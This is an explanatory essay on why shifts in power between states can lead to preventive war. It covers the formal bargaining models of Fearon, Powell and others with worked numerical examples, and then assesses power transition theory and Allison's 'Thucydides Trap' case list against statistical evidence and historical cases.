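The rising party would usually lose an early war, so it has a strong reason to promise that it will treat the declining party generously later. Slantchev's version of the model shows why such a promise fails. Two sides bargain twice over a prize worth 1 each time, and between the two rounds the declining party's chance of winning a war falls from 3/4 to 1/3. A war in the first round decides who gets the prize in both rounds. Suppose each side would lose 0.05 by fighting.

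If the declining party fights at once, it can expect 2 × 3/4 − 0.05 = 1.45, and the rising party can expect 0.45. Both would do better if the rising party gave up the entire first prize and kept a promise to give up half of the second, because the declining party would then get 1.5 and the rising party 0.5. But in the second round the rising party could get about 0.62 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for half. The declining party would get at most 0.38 in that round, for a total of 1.38. This is less than the 1.45 it can expect from fighting at once, so it attacks in the first round.

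Slantchev stresses that the promise may be sincere. The rising party wants to bind itself and would be better off if it could. A court would enforce such a contract between two companies, but states have no such court. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

In Fearon's account, a declining party fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled enough of the Gulf's oil, it could have charged more for it. Reassurances that the rising party is peaceful therefore don't address the declining party's fear, because the rising party can get what it wants without attacking.

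War can break out even when both sides understand the situation perfectly. In the examples above, they agree about the odds, know each other's aims and can see that a war would leave less to share. They fight anyway, because the declining party does better by attacking than by accepting any offer it can believe. Slantchev even suggests that uncertainty about the size of the shift can favour peace, since a declining party that thinks its decline may be mild has a reason to wait.

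The declining party also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, the rising party would gain less from its new strength, and the declining party would have less reason to go to war now. But once it faced those demands, it would lose less by giving in than by fighting. Fearon mentions that the rising party could also avoid war by giving away some of the sources of its new power. In eighteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes they did.

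Concessions meant to prevent war can also make it more likely, because they may strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell treats this as another power shift, which the concession itself would cause.

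An advantage in striking first can lead to war in a similar way. A party that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first, and so gives up some of its own power. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, no peaceful division is safe when attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a party's chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points. The threshold is the same for a single jump in power.

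### When guarding the peace costs more than fighting

Powell also describes how war can begin without a shift in power. In most bargaining models, peace costs nothing, but a state that wants to deter an attack has to pay for an army every year. If it wins a war and eliminates the threat, it can spend that money on something else.

Imagine two equal rivals, each with half of the world's resources. Each spends 0.08 of the total a year on arms, which leaves it 0.42 to live on. A war would destroy a tenth of everything and give each an even chance of taking the rest. Fighting is then worth 0.45 a year on average, more than the 0.42 from peace, because the winner no longer has to arm. Both would be better off still if they could disarm together, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed. In Powell's model, if the parties are patient, at least one side prefers war whenever it would destroy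 less than the two of them spend on deterrence.

In 1953 President Eisenhower made a similar calculation about the Soviet Union. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He seems to have believed that deterrence would work and to have worried only about its cost. The United States kept paying for deterrence and never attacked the Soviet Union, so the letter is evidence that a leader can take this reasoning seriously, but not that leaders usually act on it.

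### What strengthens the motive

Leaders do not have exact values for p, D and d. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy expects their motive for preventive war to be stronger the faster they think their military power is declining, the further behind they expect to fall, the more likely they think a later war is, and the better their chances of winning now with acceptable losses. The motive also depends on their attitude to risk, the army's influence over policy and their political security at home.

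Levy points out that a state whose capabilities are increasing may still have a reason to attack if its rival's are increasing faster. Psychology may make war more likely. In experiments, people will pay more to avoid losing something than they would have paid to get it, and a leader who regards the country's present position as rightfully its own may take large risks to keep it.

In Fearon's model, a preventive war can make sense even if the rising party would never fight. Levy gives more weight to the fear of a later attack, and thinks leaders are much readier to act if they believe war is coming anyway. The two views are compatible. Expecting a worse peace later can be reason enough to attack, but a leader who expects war in any case also no longer sees its destruction as a reason to hold back, since waiting would only postpone it.

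A large lead can also weaken the motive for war. According to Levy, a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing rival feels no immediate threat, so it may miss the safest moment to attack. It also has alternatives to war, such as finding allies or rebuilding its industry. Levy suspects that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for long-term security because alliances tend not to last.

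A weakening economy often undermines a country's army and causes unrest at home, which can give leaders two reasons to want a war. Powell shows that a ruling faction may even choose a war that is bad for the country if victory would improve the faction's chances of staying in office. Its domestic rivals would gain from peace and might offer the faction a share of the benefits, but they would have no reason to keep that promise once in power.

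For these reasons, Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive that contributes to wars rather than preventive wars as a distinct type. In later work, Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for wars caused primarily by that motive, and ties it to adverse shifts in military power. Scholars have long disputed whether the First World War meets that standard.

### Germany and the growth of Russia before 1914

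Before 1914, German leaders watched Russian military power grow and expected the trend to continue. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that he considered war unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Levy notes that many political leaders and much of the public shared this fatalism.

The bargaining model helps explain why diplomacy could not easily remove the fear. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could support the Slavs in the Balkans more aggressively and so threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have wished to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon argues that such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a bolder Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever it had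 originally intended.

Yet Fearon doubts that this logic alone caused the war. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. A government set on fighting Russia before it was too late would have had little reason to hope for that. Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, and that bluffing and misjudgment helped cause it.

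The German government's conduct is hard to interpret because leaders who want a preventive war have good reason to hide it. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg insisted that Russia must mobilise first, partly because he believed the Social Democrats in parliament would fund only a defensive war. But a government that wants conquest can also claim to be forestalling a threat. The historian Fritz Fischer, who held Germany chiefly responsible for the war, called a war preventive only if the other side really intended to attack within a few years. By that definition, Germany's war was simple aggression. Levy objects that the definition is too convenient for Fischer's thesis, and that a motive depends on what the attacker believed, not on what its target planned.

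*Was the first world war a preventive war?* sets a different test, under which the preventive motive must be the primary cause, with any others clearly secondary. The chapter applies this test to individual German decision-makers in the summer of 1914, then turns to Austria-Hungary as the starting point for another explanation. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, likewise describes an "erosion of the German paradigm", the view that Berlin played the central role. Williamson recalls that in the *New York Times* on 2 August 1914, a Harvard historian was already blaming Austrian fear of a Serb empire.

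Focusing on Vienna weakens the claim that Russian growth was the main cause of the war, but it doesn't rule out a preventive motive, since Austria-Hungary also feared decline. Russian growth explains why Germany was willing to gamble better than it explains why a quarrel over Serbia became a general war in the summer of 1914. Russia's growth was also spread over many years, which left more chances to bargain than a single jump would have.

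## Whether a slow shift is safer than a fast one

A slow change in power, such as Russia's growth before 1914, seems less dangerous than a sudden one. The single-jump threshold appears to confirm this. It is 25 percentage points when war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and ordinary economic growth shifts power by far less than that in a year.

"Gradual" can mean that each step is small, that the whole change takes a long time, or that there are no sudden jumps. A chance of winning that rises by only one point a week still goes from 10 to 90 percent in about a year and a half. A border can advance slowly for a century and then reach the only mountain pass, where the next mile decides the war. How much each property helps keep the peace depends on whether the declining party is handing over power piece by piece or the rising party is simply growing.

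### Power that one side concedes

Conceding territory can strengthen the side that receives it, as the Finns feared in 1939. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) asked whether such concessions must lead to war, since the stronger side cannot commit to making no further demands. In the model, they never do as long as the chance of winning a war changes continuously with the territory held, meaning that a small enough concession barely changes the odds.

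Two states share territory that yields 1 unit a year. Each year the rising state announces a new division of the territory, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. If the declining state fights, its odds depend on the previous year's division, because the rising state has not yet turned its latest gain into military strength. If it accepts, it gets another year of peace but starts the next year weaker. The rising state can always ask for little enough to make accepting as good as fighting for the declining state, and it prefers to do so because it can then collect what a war would have destroyed.

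In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, or p(x) = x. Let x be the rising party's share last year and x′ the share it demands now. A war costs the declining party a fixed amount c, and β is again the value of next year's resources compared with this year's. Accepting is exactly as good as fighting when

(1 − x)/(1 − β) − c = (1 − x′)/(1 − β) − βc

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the value of accepting this year and still being able to fight next year. Rearranging gives the size of each new demand:

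x′ − x = (1 − β)²c

If β is 0.9, the whole stream of resources is worth 10. Let c be 2, so a war costs the declining party a fifth of the total. Each demand is then 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A rising party that starts with half moves to 0.52, then 0.54, and at that pace would hold everything after 25 years, but the declining party gives up sooner. Once its rival holds 0.8, fighting is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to it, so in year 16 the rising party can demand the last fifth all at once. Fearon remarks that a state in this position would rather "go out of business" quietly than suffer a war it will almost surely lose.

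The declining party has not miscalculated, because what it keeps over those years is worth 3 in total, the same as it could have expected from fighting at the start (0.5 × 10 − 2). The rising party gets the other 7. If it would also have lost 2 by going to war, it too could have expected only 3 from fighting, so it gets all 4 that the two parties saved by avoiding war.

If the territory had no military value, the rising party could demand 0.7 in the first year and would then have to stop. If it has military value, the declining party concedes more slowly and its rival needs ten years to reach 0.7, but the concessions continue after that. More patience slows them further. If β is 0.99 and war still uses up a fifth of the total, each concession shrinks to 0.002.

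This slow defeat depends on the assumption that the declining party can only accept each change or fight. When p(x) = x, neither side would rather go to war than keep the existing division for good. So if every change needed both sides' consent, the declining party could refuse, and Fearon expects the division would then last. The rising party wins in the example because it can seize a slice without consent, and its rival cannot credibly threaten to fight "over a small enough piece of salami", as Fearon puts it.

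The outcome also depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. Suppose war is less costly, with c at 0.5, and each extra tenth of the territory adds only 5 points to a state's chance of winning. A shrinking state then keeps a fair chance of defending itself, and the concessions stop when the rising party holds 0.6 of the territory. If each extra tenth instead adds 20 points near an even split, every concession makes the next one harder to refuse. A state that starts with 0.4 then has to give ground until it holds only 0.05, even if it makes all the proposals itself, and it keeps that much only because taking the rest is not worth a war.

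Small states do not always yield this quietly. Fearon lists Denmark against Prussia, Finland against the Soviet Union, Poland against Germany and Chechnya against Russia as wars that the weaker side could expect to lose. The weaker side's leaders may have hoped for outside help, wanted a reputation for resisting, or had less to lose than their citizens. The model leaves out all three motives, so it predicts more peace than the historical record shows.

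### Rivers and mountain passes

A jump in the odds of winning can bring war back even when the concession is small. Fearon imagines two states with a river halfway between their capitals, where an army that gets across is certain to win. Suppose each state holds its own bank, but one has grown a little stronger and now has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. With β at 0.9 and a war costing each side 0.5, fighting is worth 3.5 to the weaker state and 5.5 to the stronger one, which gets only 5 from the present border.

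Both states would prefer a permanent border that gave the stronger one 0.6 of the land, since they would then get 6 and 4. But the weaker state would have to let its rival across the river, and a year later the rival could demand everything. The weaker state would have less than half of the land for one year and nothing afterwards, so it fights. If the two were equally strong, neither would gain from a war and the border would stay where it was. The war therefore requires both unequal strength at the start and a sudden shift in power when the stronger state crosses the river.

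Something similar happens when the two sides can divide a thing in only a few ways. For example, political parties negotiating an electoral system may have only a few workable options. Any concession then changes the odds by a fixed amount, and parties that care enough about the future may refuse even the smallest one. As a result, in Fearon's model, rough equality is stable, extreme inequality is peaceful, and war is most likely at moderate imbalances.

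In Fearon's version, any jump in power can cause a war if the parties are sufficiently patient, so even a river that gives its holder a slight advantage could be dangerous. Powell points out that a fixed loss from war becomes trivial as the future grows more valuable, and instead assumes that war destroys a fraction d of all the resources. Any jump can still cause a war if the party that wants more also makes all the demands. But if the party giving ground makes the offers, it keeps the resources saved by avoiding war. The jump then has to exceed d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when d is 0.2, and few ridges or rivers make that much difference.

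### Power that grows without anyone's consent

When power shifts through economic growth, the declining party cannot stop the shift by saying no. Germany, for example, could not refuse Russia's growth the way it could refuse to give up a province. The rising party also does not need to keep its demands small to gain strength. Peace then requires a division over time that gives each side at least what it could get by fighting.

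A simple test shows when no such division exists. Measure everything as a share of the total value of the resources over all years. By fighting in year 0, the declining party can expect (1 − p₀)(1 − d), where p₀ is its rival's chance of winning at that point. By fighting in year k, the rising party can expect pₖ(1 − d) of everything from then on. Seen from year 0, the years from k onwards make up a fraction βᵏ of the total. So if the two sides stay at peace until year k, the rising party must end up with at least βᵏpₖ(1 − d). Peace cannot last that long if the two claims add up to more than there is:

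(1 − p₀)(1 − d) + βᵏpₖ(1 − d) > 1

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the rising party's chance of winning climbs from 10 to 90 percent over 20 years, by 4 points a year. The declining party can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the resources if it fights at the start. If the yearly discount factor β is 0.98, the rising party's prospect of fighting in year 20 is worth 0.668 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.48 at the start. These claims add up to 1.20, more than the total available, so war must break out before year 20. Yet no single year's change comes close to the 25 points needed to meet Powell's condition, which compares only one year with the next. The condition is therefore sufficient for bargaining to fail, but not necessary.

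If β is 0.95, the sum is 0.98 and peace is just possible, but the rising party would have to hand over practically everything for 20 years. It could then keep 72 percent.

Counting in months instead of years would make each step a twelfth of the size but leave both sums unchanged, because the same 20 years would pass. Small steps therefore do not protect patient parties. If β is very close to 1, the test reduces to pₖ − p₀ > d/(1 − d), which is the threshold for a single jump applied to the entire shift, however long it takes. Patience shrinks the slices that a rising party can demand, but it also makes a declining party less willing to wait while its rival grows.

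The table gives the shortest steady rise from 10 to 90 percent that passes the test.

| β | War destroys 20% | War destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 years | 4 years |
| 0.98 | 47 years | 8 years |
| 0.99 | 95 years | 16 years |

A longer shift is safer, but how long it needs to be depends on how far ahead the parties look. The destructiveness of war matters at least as much as the length of the shift. With a discount factor (β) of 0.98, doubling the destruction promotes peace as much as spreading the shift over 47 years instead of 8.

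The timing of the attack follows from the same numbers. At a β of 0.98 the whole stream is worth 50, and fighting at once is worth 0.72 × 50 = 36 to the declining party. If its rival gains 4 points, fighting a year later will be worth 34.4, or 33.7 when discounted to the present. Even if the declining party received everything in the meantime, waiting would bring it only 34.7, so it attacks immediately. If its rival gained only half a point, waiting could be worth 36.1, and the rising party could offer enough to keep the peace for another year.

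Suppose the rising party gains half a point a year for ten years and 4 points a year for the next twenty. It can keep the peace for the first decade by conceding nearly everything to the declining party each year. The declining party then attacks as the fast growth begins. After ten quiet years, an observer might look for a recent quarrel to explain the war, even though both sides had expected it from the start.

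Krainin (2015) derives a formal condition for preventive war and shows that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause one, though they may do so only after a delay. Theories of power transition deal with changes over decades, whereas the bargaining literature has mostly emphasised large and rapid shifts. Krainin's result allows the same commitment problem to explain war after either kind of shift.

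Passing the test does not guarantee peace, because the table, like the single-jump threshold, assumes that the rising party leaves the declining party as much as it credibly can. If the declining party instead expects to get no more in any later year than it could by fighting, it will wait only while the rising party gains no more than about 0.7 points a year. At a β of 0.98, the rise from 10 to 90 percent would then have to take 112 years instead of 47.

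The test also assumes that total resources stay fixed. If they grew by 3 percent a year and a war would not interrupt that growth, later years would count for more. A β of 0.95 would then work like one of about 0.98, and the 20-year shift that passed the test would fail. The effect reverses if the growth comes from the rising party and would end with its defeat, because the declining party would gain much less from winning a war and so would have a reason not to attack.

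Slowness does help when nobody can be sure that the trend will continue. In the 20-year example with a β of 0.98, suppose there is an even chance that the rising party stops growing at the outset and its chance of winning stays at 10 percent. Its average chance of winning in year 20 is then 50 percent, and the sum falls from 1.20 to 0.99. The declining party may then do better by waiting. A century leaves more time than a decade for a rival's economy to stall, its government to change or a new ally to appear. But if the parties discover that the growth will continue, the original problem returns.

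### How long the two sides would fight

All these calculations treat war as a single event that eliminates the loser, but most wars stop short of total victory. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) counts 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended that way. If both sides survive, whatever made the rising party's promises worthless before the war should still make them worthless afterwards. A theory that attributes war to a commitment problem therefore has to explain how fighting solves that problem.

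Their model breaks a war into battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Surprise causes the sudden shift in power, because a side that attacks while its opponent is keeping the peace runs no risk of collapsing in that battle. They conclude that large, rapid shifts are necessary for war but not sufficient. Despite the advantage of surprise, the two sides would stay at peace if they could credibly threaten each other with a long enough war. But neither threat is believable, because both sides would want to settle at the first opportunity.

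In the example, each side has 30 units and they dispute another 12. Every battle costs each side 1 unit and carries an 18 percent chance that one of them collapses. If neither has collapsed after twelve battles, they make peace with 48 of the original 72 units left. An equal split gives each side 24, less than the 30 either could have kept by giving up the disputed units at the start. Peace becomes possible because the destruction has reduced what a surprise attack could win. However, the chance that both sides survive twelve battles is only about 9 percent, so the example shows that a war can end in negotiation but doesn't explain why so many do.

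Leventoğlu and Slantchev also describe a shift within a single battle. Their claim that rapid shifts are necessary does not extend to economic growth, where 4 points a year can be enough. But their point that a war's destructiveness depends on how long the two sides would really keep fighting does apply. A declining party that expects a quick settlement will expect less destruction. If its estimate of the destruction fell from 40 to 20 percent, with a β of 0.98, the shortest shift that could pass peacefully would lengthen from 8 years to 47.

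## How often power transitions between states have ended in war

The bargaining models show that a shift in power can lead to war, but not how often it does. Political scientists have drawn very different answers from the historical record. Graham Allison counted 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, concluded that power transitions are rare and have usually been peaceful. Much of the disagreement comes from what each counted.

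### Parity and dissatisfaction

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in the textbook *World Politics* (1958). A power transition is a power shift in which the rising party catches up with or overtakes the leading one. Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and all other states underneath. The dominant state has arranged trade, borders and diplomacy largely to suit itself. Most of the other great powers benefit enough from this order to be satisfied powers, meaning that they prefer it to the expected result of fighting to change it. A state that grows strong after others have settled the rules may not be satisfied. It can do little about the rules while it is weak, but Organski thought war was most likely once it neared the dominant state's strength, because it then had a real chance of winning.

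Williams explains in *The Balance of Power and War* that many realists expect equal strength to keep the peace, because each side can check the other. Organski thought a lopsided distribution of power was safer, because weak states could not challenge the dominant state and it had no need to attack them.

In power transition theory, the rising state attacks at about the moment of parity, whereas in the theory of preventive war the declining state attacks while it is still ahead. But a challenger whose chance of winning will rise from 45 percent this year to 60 percent in ten years has good reason to wait. Organski first expected challengers to attack shortly before they caught up, though in his later work with Jacek Kugler the wars seemed to come afterwards. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) judged the research programme progressive on the whole, but named the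 timing of these wars, who starts them and the mechanism behind them as its weak points.

Parity has no special importance in the bargaining model either, because a state is dissatisfied whenever it could expect to get more by fighting than it already has. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources and a rising party holds 30 percent of them. It becomes dissatisfied once its chance of winning passes 37.5 percent (0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3), well short of equality. A rising party that already holds half stays satisfied until its chance passes 62.5 percent.

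Kim and Morrow made a similar objection in 1992, arguing that a predictable shift should have the same effect whether it takes the rising state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's capabilities. They also doubted that grievances could build up until they caused an enormous war, because a rising state can press its demands as it grows, and a rival that sees the trend can grant them. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it is unhappy with the status quo, likes risk and expects war to do it little harm.

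William Reed gave a different explanation in 2003 for why parity makes war more likely. When two states are about equally strong, each has the most trouble judging who would win, so they are more likely to disagree about it and fail to reach a deal. On this account, parity is dangerous because of private information, and dissatisfaction matters less.

### What the statistical tests found

Organski and Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They studied pairs of contenders, the few states strong enough to compete for first place, in periods of about two decades from 1860 to 1975. They measured power by total economic output. Each of their 20 observations was one pair of states in one period. One state overtook the other in ten observations, and five of those ten pairs went to war. None of the other ten pairs went to war, whether the two states were equal or unequal.

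If overtaking had no connection with war, all five wars would fall in the overtaking half only about 1.6 percent of the time. But that calculation treats the five as separate events, and Organski and Kugler considered only four major wars, so at least two of the five pairs were fighting in the same one. Three independent wars would all fall in the overtaking half about 11 percent of the time by chance, which is much weaker evidence.

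Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, seriously objected to this test and redid it with a better procedure and different data. Their index of power combined several indicators, such as population, steel output and the size of the armed forces, instead of using economic output. Organski and Kugler had found a link between overtaking and war among the top contenders but not among the major powers as a whole. Houweling and Siccama found a link in both groups, significant at the 5 percent level.

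A significance level measures how easily chance could produce a result, not how much overtaking raises the risk of war. This distinction is especially important because war is so rare. If a pair of states has a 0.2 percent chance of going to war in a given year, tripling the risk brings it to only 0.6 percent. Over 40 years, though, the chance of at least one war would rise from about 8 percent to about 21 percent.

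These tests left out dissatisfaction, which is half of the theory. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, tried to measure it through extraordinary military buildups, reasoning that a challenger shows it wants change when it arms much faster than the dominant state. They also replaced Organski's single pyramid with many local ones to study minor powers competing in their own regions as well as major powers. War became significantly more likely when the two sides reached parity and when the challenger's buildup exceeded the dominant state's.

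A weakness of their measure is that a state also builds up its army when it fears an attack or has already decided on war for other reasons. A buildup may therefore show that war is coming without showing that discontent with the international order is the cause.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, came closest to testing the preventive argument itself. Leaders who fight a preventive war are reacting to a future they expect, so figures for current strength are of limited use. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, and found that the higher a state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely the other state in the pair was to start a war against it. This fits the logic of preventive war better than Organski's, because the rising state is the one attacked.

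A forecast made from data only approximates what leaders believed at the time. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, and in the 1950s some Western economists expected the Soviet Union to do so. A model can miss these mistaken expectations, even though a mistaken fear of being overtaken can start a war as easily as a correct one.

Even current power is hard to measure. Total output exaggerates the strength of large, poor countries. China's economy was several times the size of Britain's when the First Opium War began in 1839, but China lost badly. The index that political scientists use most often averages a state's share of the world's population, urban population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. It ranks the Soviet Union above the United States for much of the 1970s and 1980s, even though the Soviet economy was far smaller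 and falling behind in electronics. Neither measure includes nuclear weapons or how well a government can turn wealth into an effective army.

Economic figures also leave out allies. Organski thought that power came mainly from growth at home and that alliances could do little to offset it. Kim and Morrow found that calculations of a state's capabilities have to include its allies' support. A declining power has good reason to look for allies, so a rising state may have to grow well past its rival before it can expect to win. When allies are counted, the transition comes later than economic figures suggest, and sometimes it doesn't happen.

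Alliances may also explain why some of these wars become so large. Kim and Morrow argue that no government would start a war it expected to be long and ruinous, so power transitions cannot cause great wars directly. Transitions instead cause small wars, which grow when other powers join in. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, and the Second World War began as a war between Germany and Poland. Houweling and Siccama later proposed their own two-step explanation in *Escalation to world war* (1992), which starts with transitions between pairs of states and then follows their effects on the whole system.

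Lebow and Valentino found that power transitions more often resulted from wars than caused them, and that transitions seldom came about because one economy grew faster than another. In 1945, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union stood far above the other powers partly because the war had wrecked Germany and Japan and exhausted Britain. This case would count in the theory's favour in a test that only checked whether a war and a transition happened in the same period.

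They also reject the picture of a pyramid. In their reading, no state has ever dominated the other major powers long enough to arrange the world to its liking. They argue that when rising and dominant states did fight, neither was mainly trying to defend or revise the international order. If so, Organski's theory describes the motives for these wars badly, even where it predicts their timing correctly.

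### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison's count is the best known, largely because of the name "Thucydides's Trap." The novelist Herman Wouk spoke of a "Thucydidean trap" in 1980, referring to the Cold War. Allison took up the phrase around 2011 and made it famous in *Destined for War* (2017), a book about the United States and China. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists the cases that Allison's team at Harvard identified.

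| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Yes |
| 16th–17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Yes |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Yes |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Yes |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Yes |
| Late 18th to early 19th century | Britain | France | Yes |
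| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Yes |
| Late 19th to early 20th century | China and Russia | Japan | Yes |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Yes |
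| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No |
| 1990s to the present | Britain and France | Germany | No |

The team chose cases by reading histories, not by measuring power numerically. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, it looked for rivalries between rising and ruling powers in standard histories such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, checked each against specialist accounts, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. Each case had to involve a rapid shift in the balance of power between a major ruling power and a rival that could displace it, either in a region or in some domain such as control of the seas. The team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

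The procedure did not require the rising power to overtake its rival. According to the case file, the Dutch Republic kept its lead at sea through several wars with England, which had expanded its fleet from 39 major ships to 80 in two years. The 16 cases are therefore transitions that people feared, and only some of them happened. The cases also leave out most wars. Of 95 wars between states since 1816 in a standard dataset, only six met the team's criteria, though those six include both world wars.

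Sixteen cases are too few to estimate the rate of war precisely. Even if they were a fair sample, 12 wars out of 16 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, also objects to unclear definitions, omitted causes and biased selection, and points out that Allison has partly conceded the matter. An appendix to *Destined for War* answers seven criticisms, one of which is that the data set is too small for statistical use. Allison replies "Agreed" and explains that the aim was to explore a phenomenon, not to establish a law.

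Allison concedes much less about how the cases were selected. The Belfer Center says the usual problem of selection bias does not arise because the team looked for every case since 1500, not a sample. But that argument depends on an agreed list of cases, and there isn't one. NYU GSAS's *Harvard v NYU* reports that students and faculty at New York University repeated the study with the same question, method and literature and found 21 cases instead of 16. They then dropped three as dynastic or religious conflicts with little relevance to the United States and China, leaving 18.

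Relying on historians may bias the count towards war. They write at length about a rivalry that ended in a great war, but may devote only a few pages on trade to one in which the declining party gave way over thirty years. If the team missed ten peaceful transitions, the true figure would be 12 wars in 26 cases, or 46 percent. Wars may be missing too, since a ruling power that crushed a rival early would have left no rising power for historians to write about.

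The count also lacks a comparison with rivalries in which power did not shift. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, puts the average over the past five centuries at about one great power war per decade. Suppose there were usually six great powers, which makes fifteen pairs, and that each war set three of those pairs against each other. Each pair would then have a 20 percent chance of war in a decade and a 67 percent chance of at least one war in fifty years (1 − 0.8⁵), even without a power transition. The chance would be higher for longer rivalries, such as the one between the Hapsburgs and the Ottomans, which lasted for most of two centuries. These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show that 75 percent may not be far above normal for long rivalries in a warlike age.

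### Who was rising, and who attacked

Allison's critics also dispute particular cases. Joseph Nye, another Harvard political scientist, objected to treating the First World War as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, because Germany itself feared Russia's growth. The historian Arthur Waldron points out that in 1904 Japan, the rising power, launched the surprise attack, rather than Russia striking first to preserve its lead.

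France in 1519 fits the preventive pattern better. When Charles of Spain was elected Holy Roman emperor that year, Francis I of France saw Hapsburg lands surrounding him on several sides and urged allies to invade them. Sweden's entry into the Thirty Years' War is harder to classify. The case file lists Sweden as the rising power, and its army had grown from 15,000 to 45,000 men in forty years. But King Gustavus Adolphus told the Swedish nobility that the Hapsburg side was advancing on them like one wave after another, and that they should fight it abroad before it reached Sweden. The Hapsburgs were also planning a Baltic fleet at the time, so each side could see the other as the rising power.

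Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that several of Allison's wars came when a rising power's growth was about to stall. A state that is still gaining has reason to wait, but one that has peaked may attack before its prospects get worse. In 1941, for example, the United States had cut off Japan's oil and begun building a much larger navy, so Japanese planners expected their position to deteriorate every month. Japan had risen spectacularly over the previous half-century but was in relative decline during the period that mattered to the decision. If Brands and Beckley are right, these wars support the theory of preventive war more than Organski's, and labels such as "rising" depend on the years one looks at.

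### Sparta's choice and East Asia's history

The Thucydides trap is named after the Greek historian who wrote, in the usual translation, that the growth of Athens and Sparta's fear of it "made war inevitable". The Greek verb is closer to "compelled", and in Thucydides's own account the Spartans had a good deal of choice. King Archidamus advised them to negotiate while spending two or three years preparing. Athens offered arbitration under an existing treaty, but refused to lift its trade ban against Megara, a Spartan ally. The modern historian Donald Kagan doubted that Athenian power grew at all in the decade before the crisis.

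Platias and Trigkas, in *Unravelling the Thucydides' Trap*, attribute the phrase to a selective reading of Thucydides. Alan Misenheimer's case study for the National Defense University similarly concludes that the trap usefully draws attention to Thucydides but fails as a way to predict wars, because wars normally start when leaders reject their other options. Allison can fairly reply that four of the 16 cases ended peacefully and that *Destined for War* never calls war unavoidable. Even if he misread Thucydides, that would not change the other cases, so it would weaken the trap's name more than his argument.

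Almost all the evidence comes from Europe. In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and David Kang reviewed articles on power transition theory in leading journals and found that the most studied case was the rivalry between Britain and Germany. None of the articles discussed an East Asian case from before the late nineteenth century. Ma and Kang conclude that scholars expect transitions to cause war because they studied a region and a period in which great powers fought often. East Asia had a different order. China was at its centre for long stretches, and Korea, Vietnam and Japan shared many Chinese ideas about rank and conduct. Ma and Kang argue that the region's ruling dynasties had more to fear from trouble at home than from rising neighbours.

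But East Asia did have such wars. The Jurchens took northern China from the Song dynasty in the twelfth century, and the Mongols conquered the rest in the thirteenth. In the seventeenth, the Manchus, another rising power from the north, defeated what was left of the Ming after rebels had captured Beijing. The region looks more peaceful if one counts only the states that shared Chinese ideas of order and leaves out the peoples of the steppe and forest who did not. Those shared ideas might have kept the peace, which would fit Organski's view that satisfied states do not fight over rank.

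Xi Jinping raised the Thucydides Trap with Donald Trump at their summit in May 2026 and again in September. *Enough About the 'Thucydides Trap' Already* (2026), a commentary on the first meeting, argues that the idea denies nations any control over their actions and that fear of the trap can have real effects. The first claim is unfair to Allison, but the second is right, as the fatalism of Germany's leaders before 1914 showed.

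### Wars that nobody had to fight

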